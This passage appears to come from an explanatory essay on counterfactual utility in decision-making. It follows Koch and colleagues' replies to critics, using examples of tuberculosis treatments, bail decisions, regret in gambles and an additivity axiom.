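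Koch and colleagues reply that the critics define the gambles too narrowly. Counterfactual preferences can violate the axioms when a gamble specifies only what actually happens to the patient, but an agent that maximises expected counterfactual utility satisfies all the axioms when a gamble specifies the action and all of the patient's potential outcomes.

In the tuberculosis example, this means that giving strong antibiotics instead of no treatment is a different prospect from giving strong antibiotics instead of weak ones. The three comparisons involve six prospects, two in each, so they don't form a cycle. If the doctor compares all three treatments at once, using a single utility and a single joint distribution, each treatment has one expected utility, which gives a consistent ranking.

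A critic could answer that a patient with resistant tuberculosis is equally ill whatever the doctor's other options were. Distinguishing between prospects in this way also doesn't protect a doctor who considers one pair of treatments at a time. Suppose the patient's outcomes under the three treatments are independent, so each switch helps more people than it harms. The doctor would then pay a small fee for each switch and end up back at no treatment with less money. To avoid this, the doctor has to consider all the options together or keep the default fixed.

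Koch and colleagues also defend the roulette utility by applying it to a different decision. Suppose that 5/6 of arrestees would not be rearrested if a judge released them without conditions, and 6/7 would not be if the judge imposed cash bail. If the two outcomes are independent, bail prevents rearrest for 1/7 of people and causes it for 5/42. A judge who thinks the state should be especially careful not to cause harm through coercion could reasonably prefer release, so the utility may be defensible for someone deciding how to treat other people, even though it seemed absurd for someone choosing a gun.

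Many people's choices also seem to depend on what they might have had instead. In a well-known pair of experiments, most people preferred $3,000 for certain to an 80% chance of $4,000, but preferred a 20% chance of $4,000 to a 25% chance of $3,000. The second choice only divides the first choice's probabilities by four, so no utility that depends only on the money received can explain both preferences. Koch and colleagues show that a utility that includes regret over the rejected gamble can explain both if the two gambles are independent. This is evidence that people have such preferences, but it doesn't settle whether a doctor or a public agency should act on them.

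Sarvet and Stensrud object that using counterfactuals in public policy "coerces conformity to an unverifiable metaphysics". Koch and colleagues answer that decision-makers should choose their own utilities, and that a statistician's job is to find the best decision for the chosen utility and report how uncertain it is.

The axioms specify how to rank actions for a given joint distribution, but not which joint distribution is correct. In the running trial with λ = 2, the agent has coherent preferences under every model that fits the results but still doesn't know whether to act. Koch and colleagues acknowledge that bounds on the joint distribution may not settle such a choice.

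They also identify the extra axiom that makes a utility additive. The agent must be indifferent between two situations if it takes the same action in both, the patients have the same characteristics, and each potential outcome has the same distribution. It may care about what would have happened under other actions, but not about how those outcomes are paired in the same person. An agent that accepts this axiom does not need the joint distribution. But it must then regard a treatment that kills 10% of patients who would otherwise have lived as no worse than one that kills nobody, if the two treatments have the same recovery rate and the agent has no other reason to prefer either.
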